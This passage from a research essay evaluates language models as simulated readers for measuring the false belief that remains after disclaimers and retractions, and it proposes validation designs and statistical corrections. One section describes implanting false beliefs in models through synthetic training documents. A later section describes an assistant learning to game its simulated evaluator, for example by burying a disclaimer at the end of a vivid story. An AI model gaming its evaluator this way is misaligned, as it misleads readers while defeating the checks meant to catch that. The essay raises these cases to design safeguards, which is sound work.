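A stand-in model that misreads a denial would make the second of the two errors described earlier, so its handling of negation needs separate testing. Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023), in *Language models are not naysayers*, tested GPT-neo, GPT-3 and InstructGPT on several negation benchmarks. The models were often insensitive to negation and failed to reason with it. Larger models did no better and sometimes did worse, according to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), though training models to follow instructions helped.

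Language models still have trouble with negation. The same paper cites an audit by Elkins and Chun (2026) in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time when the prohibition used a simple negation, and 100% of the time when the negation was compound. In the paper's own tests, accuracy changed dramatically depending on whether a negation was a prefix or the word "not," even when the meaning was identical. An evaluator should therefore try a denial in several wordings before trusting a model's estimate of its effect.

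Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, examined the internal workings of six open-weight models as they completed sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a ..." They compared the scores each model gave to a right and a wrong ending, so guessing would be correct half the time. The right ending scored higher for 92% to 97% of the sentences without a negation, but for only 45% to 58% of those with one.

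Yet adding the negation moved the models' preferences in the right direction in 95% to 98% of cases. For example, a model might favor "frog" over "mammal" by 50 to 1 without the "not" and by 2 to 1 with it. The negation would weaken the preference, but not enough to change the model's answer.

Language models' errors with negation resemble the way people only partly discount a claim, but the causes seem to differ. Zhou and colleagues traced the models' errors to parts of the later layers that favor words that often occur together. Disabling some of these parts raised Llama 3.1's accuracy on negated sentences from 50.5% to 67.8%. If a stand-in reader has the same weakness, the belief it retains after a denial may depend on how often words like "lead" and "water" appear together. People's remaining belief seems to depend more on whether the claim explains something else in the story.

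In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested models, including commercial ones, on a larger benchmark. They took questions that the models could answer, such as "What is the capital of Spain?", and inserted a negation. Depending on the model, 37% to 71% of responses repeated the original answer, such as "Madrid" for "What is not the capital of Spain?" The figure was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. Models repeated the original answer more often when they had been more confident in it.

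Citing Mayo and colleagues among others, Yoon and colleagues contrast this with accounts in which people handle negation by first bringing the original meaning to mind and then using it to work out what to exclude. In the models, the negation mainly weakened the original answer and strengthened a favored alternative of the same kind, such as "Paris." When the original answer had strong support, the weakening wasn't enough to displace it.

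It is unclear how much this would affect a stand-in reader. "What is *not* the capital of Spain?" is an unusual question, and naming an alternative is a different task from reading a denial and estimating how likely the claim is. Models also have no confident answer to repeat when the claim is about an invented brand. They could have more trouble with denials of familiar myths.

In memory experiments, people are less likely to remember something after denying a wrong description of it than after affirming a correct one. Capuano, Boschert and Kaup (2025), in *Negation-Induced Forgetting in LLMs*, adapted one of these experiments for three models and found the effect in ChatGPT-3.5. This is the right kind of test for a stand-in reader because it looks for a specific human pattern, not just mistakes. However, it measures memory rather than belief in the denied description.

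### Repetition made statements seem truer to GPT-3

In *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023) tested whether GPT-3 shows the illusory truth effect. They gave the same rating task to 1,000 people and 1,000 participants simulated by GPT-3. Each participant rated 32 statements, such as "The Slateford Aqueduct has 100 arches", for truth, interest, importance or cheerfulness. Each then rated a second set of 32, half of them repeated from the first.

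| Change in truth rating for repeated statements (scale of 1 to 6) | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| First rated on something other than truth | +0.26 (0.12 to 0.39) | +0.54 (0.22 to 0.95) |
| First rated on truth | –0.07 (–0.27 to 0.13) | 0.00 (–0.36 to 0.44) |

For both people and GPT-3, repeating a statement raised its truth rating only if its truth had not already been rated. Repetition had no clear effect on ratings of interest, importance or cheerfulness. For both, the gain in truth ratings was smaller for statements rated as truer to begin with. The estimated gain was twice as large for GPT-3 as for people, but the uncertainty intervals overlap, so the real gains may be similar.

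GPT-3 matched people less well on individual statements. It gave "Spiders have exactly six legs" the highest possible truth rating on average, while people gave it 2.0. The effect of repetition also varied more across statements for GPT-3 than for people. GPT-3 could therefore have been far off in predicting the effect for a single claim, even though it got the overall pattern right.

The causes may differ as well. People's higher ratings probably came from familiarity. GPT-3 had no memory of the first round, so Griffin and colleagues began the second prompt with a recap of its earlier ratings, and the model may have treated a sentence's presence in that prompt as a sign of its truth. The recap doesn't fade as memory does, so this set-up can't show how the effect changes over time.

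In a second study, Griffin and colleagues used GPT-3 to simulate an experiment that had been run on 7,286 people in 15 countries. People had agreed slightly less with a news article when it blamed immigrants, by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale, although the original researchers had predicted the opposite. Agreement also fell in the GPT-3 simulation, but by 0.93 points, about eight times as much. An estimate with the right sign but such a large error in size is of little use for measuring residual effects.

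### Do models respond to corrections as people do?

Several recent studies test something close to a retraction. One of them, *DERELAB* (2026), examines conclusions that hold by default until new information undermines them. For example, the conclusion that a bird can fly no longer follows once the bird turns out to be a penguin. Several models correctly labeled the new information as weakening a conclusion, but in the same turn still said that the conclusion followed.

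This recalls the students who remembered that the warehouse closet was empty and still blamed the paint, but the resemblance may be superficial. If information only weakens a conclusion, someone can consistently say so and still think the conclusion more likely than not. The students also remembered the retraction much more reliably than Gemma-4-31B labeled weakening updates. In another version of the test, the share of these updates that the model labeled correctly dropped from 97% to 26%.

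Models also follow false information that they could have corrected. *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning* (2025) added misinformation to questions that models could otherwise answer correctly. When explicitly told to correct the misinformation, the models did so in only 48.25% of cases and followed it in 31%.

In a study of conformity, language models seemed easier to mislead than to correct. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, had four small open-weight models answer 2,500 questions, then showed them the answers of six simulated peers and asked again. The models abandoned 15.6% of their right answers when the peers disagreed and 62.9% when all six gave the same wrong answer. They corrected 32.7% of their wrong answers when the peers disagreed and only 51.5% when all six gave the right answer.

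Qu and colleagues relate this to Johnson and Seifert's finding that a correction does little without an explanation. They also point out that the questions a model first got wrong were probably harder. In the comparison condition, three of the disagreeing peers gave the right answer and the others each gave a different wrong one, so the peers were already helping models to reach the right answer. Subtracting that condition adds to the asymmetry. Without the subtraction, the contrast is smaller, at 63% against 52%.

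The models behind the average also differed widely. Qwen2.5-7B switched to the unanimous answer nearly every time, whether it was right (98%) or wrong (96%). Gemma 2 9B corrected only 5% of its wrong answers and abandoned 18% of its right ones. All of these models were revising their own answers after reading other opinions, and none read a claim that its source then withdrew.

In *When Generated Information Returns*, Liu (2026) studied how false claims persist as models rewrite one another's articles. Four models wrote short articles about 12 factual matters from a mixture of accurate and inaccurate accounts. In some runs, the models also received the previous round's articles. By the last round, articles from these runs contained the complete false claim more often than articles from the other runs (by 7.29 percentage points) but endorsed it less often (by 8.33 points). An article might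 contain a claim without endorsing it by, for example, attributing it to someone and leaving the matter open.

Liu's result suggests that disclaimed claims may become more common as AI-written articles circulate. For example, a rewritten Halden story could repeat every detail about the lead, with "according to some reports" as its only disclaimer. The result is about what models write, so it can't show how readers respond to a correction.

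Two other findings do not directly test whether language models discount retractions. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) reports that simulated jurors formed "sticky early impressions," as legal psychologists have found with people, but it studies the effect of defendants' statements rather than of a judge's instruction to disregard evidence. A press report in the AI Incident Database describes a study in which GPT-4o mini assessed 217 retracted or low-quality scientific papers and never mentioned a retraction or other concern. The model may not have known about the retractions, in which case it had nothing to discount.

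### Reading a disclaimer and training on one

In all the tests described so far, the model had the relevant text in its prompt. Training, by contrast, changes the model itself. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained models on tens of thousands of AI-written documents that presented a false claim as true, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. Afterwards, the models usually answered as if the claim were true, used it in related tasks and defended it when challenged.

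The researchers then put a disclaimer at the top of every document. A short version said the document was synthetic and that someone had inserted it to make models believe something false. A longer one also listed the false parts. Both reduced the models' acceptance of blatantly false claims, such as a wrong law of gravity, but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. Making the disclaimer more conspicuous didn't help. When Slocum and colleagues asked models directly whether such documents were trustworthy, the models easily spotted the disclaimer and recognized that the documents were false.

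Slocum and colleagues found one instruction that did work. They trained a model on conversations that opened by calling the claims false and telling the model to pretend they were true. Once they removed the instruction, the model no longer answered as if the claims were true. They suspect that training had tied the claims to a role the model was playing. The same approach was only partly effective with ordinary documents.

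False claims in a prompt affected models less deeply than direct training did. Models used the claims in many tasks, but often abandoned them when another model argued against them or when the researchers told the models to question what they had learned. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to reduce this difference by training a model to treat whatever appeared in a marked part of its prompt as established knowledge. The method worked almost as well as direct training on some tests but less well on others.

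The trained models are not a good example of dissociation, in which people remember a claim but no longer connect it with its disclaimer. A person reads the Halden item once, while these models trained on a claim and its disclaimer thousands of times, and people who see repeated retractions of a repeated claim tend to discount it more. The result is poor evidence of what a person would believe after two weeks, or of how a stand-in would answer with the note in its prompt.

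Training matters for stand-in readers mainly because it can distort the baseline. Suppose a model was trained on many articles that repeated a false rumor about a real brand in order to deny it. Its belief rating for the rumor might be 35 before it reads a disclaimed text, compared with 20 for people who had never heard the rumor. If the model's rating was still 35 afterward, the residual effect would appear to be zero, but measured from people's baseline it would be 15 points.

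An invented brand avoids this problem at first, because models have not seen it in training. Once researchers publish the Halden materials online, however, later models may train on them, including the statements that the story is false. Researchers should therefore change the brand and the details each time they reuse the test.

### A direct comparison

No published study seems to have given people and language models the same claims and retractions and then compared the belief that remained. The simplest first step would be to run models on the materials from existing human experiments. But many papers describe the warehouse fire story and its results, so a model asked about the empty closet might reproduce the published findings instead of responding to the story. Moving the fire to a bakery and changing other details would reduce this risk somewhat, but new stories with new human data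 would be better.

Suppose researchers write 40 news reports about invented events, each in six versions.

| Version | What it would show |
|---|---|
| No claim | What readers believe anyway |
| Claim alone | How much the claim persuades |
| Claim, then a retraction by the same source | The residual effect |
| Claim, then the same retraction with another explanation | Whether the explanation lowers belief as much in models as in people |
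| Claim, then a retraction by someone with an interest in denying it | Whether the retraction's source matters equally to both |
| Denial alone | Whether the model misreads negations |

Each person reads six of the reports, one in each version, and rates the claims on a 0–100 scale. With 4,000 people, each version of each report gets 100 ratings. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25, the standard error is 2.5 points for each mean and about 3.5 points for each report's residual effect. The researchers should also check the results using only the first report each person reads, to rule out carryover.

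The models answer the same questions about the same versions, both as judges and as simulated participants. The researchers should finalize the prompts and store the models' answers before collecting any human data, so that nobody can adjust the simulation to match the human results.

Researchers can then compare the average residual effects with an equivalence test. If the gap between the model's residual effect and people's has a standard deviation of 10 points across reports, the average gap over 40 reports has a standard error of 1.6 points. With an equivalence limit of 5 points, an observed average gap of 2 points would pass and one of 3 would fail. Researchers should test retractions and denials separately, since errors in opposite directions could otherwise cancel out.

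They also need to know whether the model identifies which reports leave the most belief behind. Even a perfect stand-in would not correlate perfectly with the human results, which contain chance error. If the true residual effects have a standard deviation of 10 points, their variance is 100, and the error adds 12.5. The highest expected correlation is then the square root of 100/112.5, or about 0.94. A correlation of 0.8 would be a good result, but a model that reached only 0.3 would be little help in choosing between texts, even if its average were accurate.

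To include a delay, the researchers would need another 4,000 people who answer only after two weeks, so they would have to recruit about 5,700 if 70% return. The models would answer once with the report in view and once from a memory trace. If their answers from the trace were closer to people's delayed answers, but their answers from the full text were closer to people's immediate ones, that would be good evidence that forgetting explains the change. If neither set was close even to the immediate answers, the problem would be how the model reads retractions, and a better simulation of memory would not fix it.

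## When can a stand-in reader's verdict be trusted?

Without a direct test on retractions, the best evidence about stand-in readers comes from studies of ordinary persuasion. Researchers have compared models with people who read comments, saw other people's opinions or looked at labeled headlines, and have used models to predict the results of whole experiments. The findings seem to conflict, partly because the studies test different abilities. A model can often identify the more persuasive of two messages and still badly misjudge how much either one changes people's beliefs.

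### Matching models to 391 people

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues ran the closest test so far in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (July 2026). They asked 391 people in the UK about universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs. Participants gave their view on a five-point scale from –2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They then read three comments from a Reddit forum where users try to change one another's minds, gave their view again, and ranked the comments by how convincing they were.

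Six models then simulated each person. The prompt contained the same comments and the person's starting view, familiarity with the topic, demographic details and personality scores.

| Model | People's final view minus the model's, on average | Average error per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | –0.02 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | –0.06 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.06 | 0.74 |
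| GPT-5 Mini | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.12 | 0.90 |

After a correction for running six tests, only Llama's average differed significantly from people's. By a rough calculation from the published p-values, the other five models' averages are each probably within 3 or 4 points of people's on a 0–100 scale.

The errors for individual people were much larger, equivalent to 16 to 23 points out of 100. Pohl and colleagues also found that differences on particular topics and sets of comments canceled out in the overall average. In *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, Gupta (2026) similarly reports that "digital twins," which are simulations of particular people, don't yet reproduce those people's views.

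Being given people's starting views helped the models a lot. Many people didn't change their minds, so a forecast that everyone would keep their starting view might also have done fairly well. When the models had to predict the starting views from demographics and personality, all six got the overall distribution wrong, and their final answers differed significantly from people's. Removing the demographic and personality details but keeping the starting views made no consistent difference.

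Even with the starting views, the simulated readers changed their answers more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. A stand-in can therefore get the average right and still miss the few readers who are badly misled.

Most of the models also tended towards neutral answers. Suppose a stand-in moves every belief a fifth of the way towards 50. The Halden baseline of 20 would become 26, and the belief of 35 after the disclaimed item would become 38, so the residual effect would shrink from 15 points to 12.

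The models' rankings of the comments were almost unrelated to people's, with average correlations between –0.04 and 0.02. People disagreed so much about the comments that there was little shared preference to predict, so this is weak evidence against using a model to choose between drafts. The wording of the question also affected some models more than people. People's support for a basic income fell by 0.43 points when the statement favored it and 0.36 when the statement opposed it. For Gemini, the falls were 0.54 and 0.05. An evaluator should therefore ask a stand-in both whether Halden filters leach lead and whether they are free of it.

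For an invented brand, answers from people in the no-claim arm can serve as the starting views. An evaluator could give the stand-in these answers and ask how each person's belief would change after reading the text. One group would be enough for any number of drafts about the same claim. But Pohl and colleagues warn that the comments were public, so models may have seen them, and people's reactions to them, in training. Some of the apparent accuracy could therefore be memorization.

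### Following others, and responding to labels

Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, tested 12 open-weight models against 341 people from an earlier experiment. In that experiment, people rated how much they believed political statements, saw other participants' ratings, and could then change their own. The models received each person's demographic details and personality scores, but not their starting beliefs.

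The models again got the starting beliefs wrong. Their best correlation with individual people's ratings was 0.31. Models that reason at length rated the statements 1.45 out of 4 on average, compared with 2.25 for people. Two thirds of the statements were false, so these models may have been judging whether the statements were true instead of predicting how people would rate them.

The models' changes of belief were only weakly related to people's, and 11 of the 12 models conformed more than people did. The correlation between how far others' views were from a participant's own and how much the participant's belief changed was 0.32 among people and as high as 0.55 among the models. A stand-in reader with this tendency would probably overstate the effect of a story that quotes a dozen worried Halden customers.

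Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, studied accuracy labels, which are closer to a disclaimer. They had 522 people rate the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. Some saw a label giving an AI system's assessment of each headline, ranging from "Inaccurate" to "Accurate." Three language models rated the same headlines, standing in for the same people.

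The labels slightly raised the average rating given by people and by all three models, but the size of the effect differed. The labels accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in people's ratings, 0.2% in GPT-5.2's, 0.1% in Gemma 2 9B's and 16.8% in Llama 3.2 3B's. The Llama figure may exaggerate how many points the labels added to its ratings, because the researchers had removed random variation from the models' answers. When there is less variation, a shift of the same size accounts for a larger share of it.

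The models did better at predicting which headlines would gain or lose credibility, with correlations from 0.72 for Llama to 0.86 for GPT-5.2. However, a model could achieve much of this correlation just by predicting lower ratings after "Inaccurate" and higher ratings after "Accurate". Choosing between two versions of a Halden note would be harder, because both should lower belief. Hoq and Weninger conclude that models may be useful for screening hypotheses but not for estimating realistic effect sizes.

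### The optimists' case

The strongest evidence for simulated experiments comes from a July 2026 study in *Nature* by Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues. According to *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, a report in the German newspaper taz, they gave GPT-4 the designs of 70 US survey experiments, which had included more than 119,000 people. GPT-4 simulated the answers of fictional participants, and the predicted effects closely matched the real ones. It was usually right about which persuasive messages would work better, according to *Inteligencia artificial y encuestas electorales* (2026), a report in the Spanish newspaper La Nueva España.

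Memorization doesn't seem to explain all of this. Luke Hewitt and colleagues circulated an earlier version of the study in 2024. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) points out that this version included unpublished experiments, whose results the model could not have read, and that GPT-4's predictions were in many cases more reliable than human experts'.

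*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) used language models to predict the outcomes of 276 field experiments from economics. The predictions were correct for 78% of them, though less accurate on subjects such as ethnicity and social norms. Hoq and Weninger cite a replication project in which GPT-4 reproduced between 73% and 81% of the main effects in published psychology experiments, but only 46% to 63% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. If a note works better on a modest claim than on an alarming one, that is an interaction.

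Training models on past experiments may help further. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. For studies left out of the training data, the best model's predictions were 36% more closely aligned with the distribution of people's answers.

GPT-4 overestimated the effects in the *Nature* study by a factor of about two, as human forecasters also tended to do, and its predictions were much less accurate for 15 large studies involving field experiments. Overestimating an effect twofold is a serious problem for planning a study, which Stanford HAI's *social science moves in silico* suggests as a use for simulated participants. If a model predicts a 10-point effect and the true effect is 5 points, the sample-size rule given earlier would recommend 100 people per arm when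 the study needs 400.

If a stand-in exaggerated all effects by the same factor, the discount rate would not change. For example, if it doubled both the 40 points that the Halden claim adds and the 25 that the note removes, the rate would still be 62.5%, although the residual effect would double from 15 points to 30. But nobody has shown that models exaggerate the effects of claims and disclaimers equally, and the memory problems described earlier suggest that they may exaggerate the effect of disclaimers more.

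### Realistic answers with the wrong effects

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether human-like answers are a good reason to trust a stand-in. They used a climate experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries had received one of 11 messages or exercises, or none. Three inexpensive models predicted each person's belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and environmental action.

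The language models' predictions of individual answers were off by 24 to 26 points out of 100. Simple statistical models fitted to human data did about as well, with errors of 23 to 24 points. But the language models' estimates of how much the messages changed the answers were off by about 9 points, twice the error of the statistical models. Across countries, the realism of the language models' answers was almost unrelated to the accuracy of their estimated effects (a correlation of 0.10).

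A stand-in could put belief in the Halden claim at 20 both with and without the disclaimed story. Its answers would be exactly right in the no-claim arm and 15 points too low in the other, which is good accuracy by the standards of these studies, but it would miss the entire 15-point residual effect. So Kolluri and colleagues' 36% improvement in matching answers doesn't guarantee a similar improvement in estimating effects.

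Li and Ji also found that beliefs and actions were more strongly correlated in the models' answers than in people's. Among people, the correlation between believing in climate change and taking action was 0.11, but in one model's answers it was between 0.39 and 0.75, depending on the prompt. A stand-in could therefore predict belief in the Halden claim fairly well and still be wrong about who would buy the filter.

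### What each use requires

| Use | What the stand-in has to get right | What current evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking drafts | The order of the effects | Often reasonable for very different messages, uncertain for similar drafts |
| Detecting an effect | Whether people would show one at all | Useful for deciding what to test on people |
| Estimating its size | The number of points | Only with human data to correct it |
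| Certifying that there is no effect | That any effect is below a set limit | Not without human data |

Ranking drafts is the least demanding use of a stand-in reader, because one that doubles every effect still puts them in the right order. In *Validating language models as study participants*, Jessica Hullman notes that supporters of simulated participants point to moderate or high correlations with human results, which is the right sort of evidence for ranking. If effects are roughly bell-shaped, a stand-in with a correlation of 0.8 puts two randomly chosen texts in the right order about 80% of the time. At 0.3, it does so about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation should come from texts as similar to one another as the drafts are, because two wordings of the same note are harder to rank than a frightening story and a dull one.

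An evaluator needs a cutoff that separates texts that mislead people from texts that don't. Statistical significance can't provide it, because with enough simulated readers even a tiny quirk of the model becomes significant. Hoq and Weninger mention replications in which models produced significant effects where the original studies had found none. A better cutoff would be an effect size that the model rarely reaches on texts that had no detectable effect on large samples of people.

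Suppose that 20 of an assistant's 200 outputs leave a false impression, and that at some cutoff the stand-in flags 80% of these and 20% of the other 180, or 16 + 36 = 52 outputs. Testing only those 52 on people would find 16 of the 20 misleading outputs with about a quarter of the testing needed for all 200. The 148 unflagged outputs would still include the other four.

A stand-in's estimate of the size of a false impression is useful only if its errors are small compared with the differences that matter. If a stand-in is right on average but its errors have a standard deviation of 6 points across texts, its estimate for any one text could be 12 points too high or too low.

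That rules out certifying a single text as harmless. With a limit of 5 points, the true effect could be 10 even if the simulated effect were zero. A tendency to overrate disclaimers would also do the most damage in certification.

### Correcting a stand-in with a small human study

An evaluator who can't afford to test every output on people can test a random sample of them and use the results to correct the stand-in:

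estimate = mean simulated effect over all outputs + mean (human effect − simulated effect) over the random sample

Suppose a stand-in reader shows an average residual effect of 6 points across 200 disclaimed outputs. The evaluator picks 40 of them at random and runs a human experiment on each, with no-claim and disclaimed arms. If the human effect for those 40 is on average 5 points larger than the simulated one, the corrected estimate for all 200 is 6 + 5 = 11 points.

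If the average effect in the 40 outputs was 12 points in people and 7 in the stand-in, but the stand-in's average for all 200 was 6, then the 40 were probably somewhat more misleading than the full set. The formula therefore lowers the estimate from 12, which the human results alone would give, to 11.

van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, develop a family of estimators that combine human data with model predictions in this way. These estimators remain unbiased even if the model is wrong, as long as the study meets their design conditions. Here, the essential condition is random selection. If the evaluator tested the 40 outputs that looked most worrying, the gap of 5 points might not apply to the rest.

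The precision of the estimate depends on how much the gap varies. Write N for the number of outputs and n for the number tested on people. Let σ_H be the standard deviation of the measured human effects from output to output, and σ_D that of the gaps (human minus simulated). Then:

variance of the estimate = σ_D² × (1/n − 1/N) + σ_H²/N

One part of the variance, σ_H²/N, would remain even if people had tested all N outputs and the estimate were just the human mean, because the 200 outputs are themselves a sample of what the assistant might write. The other part is the extra uncertainty from measuring the gap on only n of them.

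With human data alone, the variance would be σ_H²/n. Subtracting the variance of the combined estimate from this leaves:

reduction in variance = (σ_H² − σ_D²) × (1/n − 1/N)

The combined estimate beats human data alone exactly when the gaps between the stand-in's results and human readers' results vary less than the human effects do. The average gap doesn't matter, because a stand-in that is always 30 points too low is easy to correct. A stand-in that is right on average may still be useless if its errors on individual outputs are unpredictable.

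In the table, σ_H is 10 points and the simulated effects have a standard deviation of 8.

| Method | σ_D | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| People test 40 outputs, no stand-in | – | 1.6 |
| The same, with a stand-in that correlates 0.8 with people | 6.0 | 1.1 |
| The same, with a stand-in that correlates 0.3 with people | 10.8 | 1.7 |
| People test all 200 outputs | – | 0.7 |

With the better stand-in, the 95% interval around the estimate of 11 runs from about 9 to 13. Without it, the evaluator would have needed to test about 82 outputs on people to get the same precision. The worse stand-in adds slightly more noise than it removes. Even an unlimited number of additional outputs and simulated readings would lower the better stand-in's standard error only to 0.95.

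The stand-in's estimates provide a gain only if their correlation with the human effects exceeds σ_S/(2σ_H), where σ_S is the standard deviation of the estimates and σ_H that of the human effects. In this example, the threshold is 0.4. A stand-in that exactly doubled every human effect would provide no gain despite a perfect correlation. For an output with a true effect of 10, its estimate would be 20, leaving a gap of –10. Every gap would be as large as the effect, so the gaps would vary just as much as the effects.

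The evaluator can correct for this by multiplying every simulated effect by the same factor before using the formula. The best factor is the correlation times σ_H/σ_S, which would be one half for the stand-in that doubles everything. For the weak stand-in in the table, the best factor is about 0.38. Using it lowers the standard error from 1.7 to 1.5, which is slightly lower than with no stand-in. The evaluator has to estimate this factor too, preferably from earlier human data, because estimating it from the same 40 outputs can introduce a small bias.

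The corrected figure is an average, so it doesn't show which of the 200 outputs mislead people. It could also be close to zero even if a few outputs are harmful, because many others lower belief. The evaluator can look for harmful outputs in the 40 human results, but a sample of 40 has only about a one in three chance of including any of the worst 1% of outputs.

### Training a system against its stand-in

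A developer with a cheap stand-in may want to use it for training as well as evaluation. The developer could have an assistant write many versions of a disclaimed story and reward it for the versions with the smallest simulated residual effect. The assistant may then learn to write text that scores well with the stand-in but still misleads people.

Even picking one draft carries some of this risk. Suppose an assistant writes 100 versions of the Halden item. Their true residual effects average 15 points with a standard deviation of 3, and the stand-in's estimates are right on average but have errors with a standard deviation of 6. The version with the lowest estimate will typically score about –2, so the false impression seems to have gone, but its expected true effect is about 12 points. Most of the apparent improvement comes from selecting a version whose effect the stand-in underestimated.

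Training can make a stand-in reader's errors worse, because the assistant can learn to cause them. If the stand-in always detects the words "this story is invented," the assistant could earn full reward by putting them at the bottom of a long and vivid story, where many people would never read them.

Direct evidence on training against simulated readers is scarce, but Li and Ji found a similar problem with prompts. They looked for the prompt that produced the most realistic answers, using only people who had received no message. The prompt that did best included examples of answers from similar people, but it increased the error in estimated effects in eight of nine comparisons. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions of environmental action, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A prompt that asked the models to reason through a psychological theory reduced the error in eight of nine comparisons,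 but it didn't consistently do better on the realism test.

Optimizing against a stand-in sometimes works for people too. Soós and colleagues trained an AI news writer on articles chosen by their simulator, and real readers also learned slightly more from it. But a developer can't tell from simulated scores whether the improvement carries over to people. Applying the correction from an earlier human study won't solve this, because the gap between people and the stand-in may be different for the new outputs. The developer has to test a fresh random sample of the trained assistant's outputs on people. If simulated effects keep falling from one round of training to the next while human effects stay the same, the assistant is learning what works on the stand-in rather than on people.

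### A validation checklist

1. Test the stand-in on texts that it has not seen and that nobody used to choose its prompt or settings. Write new ones where possible. Trying ten prompts on the same 40 texts and keeping the best also makes that prompt look better than it is, so keep some human results in reserve.

2. Hold out whole types of disclaimer as well as individual texts. For example, calibrate the stand-in on warnings, hedges, denials and retractions, then see how well it predicts the effect of fiction labels, and repeat with each of the other types held out. Stanford HAI reports that simulated participants don't generalize well to new settings, so a stand-in that has only ever faced notes like Halden's should not be used to approve a novel.

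3. Include texts that leave no false impression in people and texts that lower belief, such as some denials. Report the errors for each kind separately.

4. Compare effects as well as answers. Check the order of the effects if the stand-in will rank drafts, and their size in points if it will do anything more.

5. Repeat the tests whenever the model or the prompt changes. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (2024), Lippert, Dreber and colleagues compared two generations of OpenAI's models on the same experiment. GPT-4's forecasts correlated 0.89 with the results, about as well as those of human experts, while GPT-3.5's correlated only 0.07. A newer model isn't always better, however, and in Pohl and colleagues' study a lightweight Gemini model made smaller errors than GPT-5.2.

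6. If anyone has used the stand-in to train or select outputs, test a new random sample of those outputs on people before relying on its scores again. A second stand-in that played no part in the training can give an early warning, but it may share the first one's mistakes.
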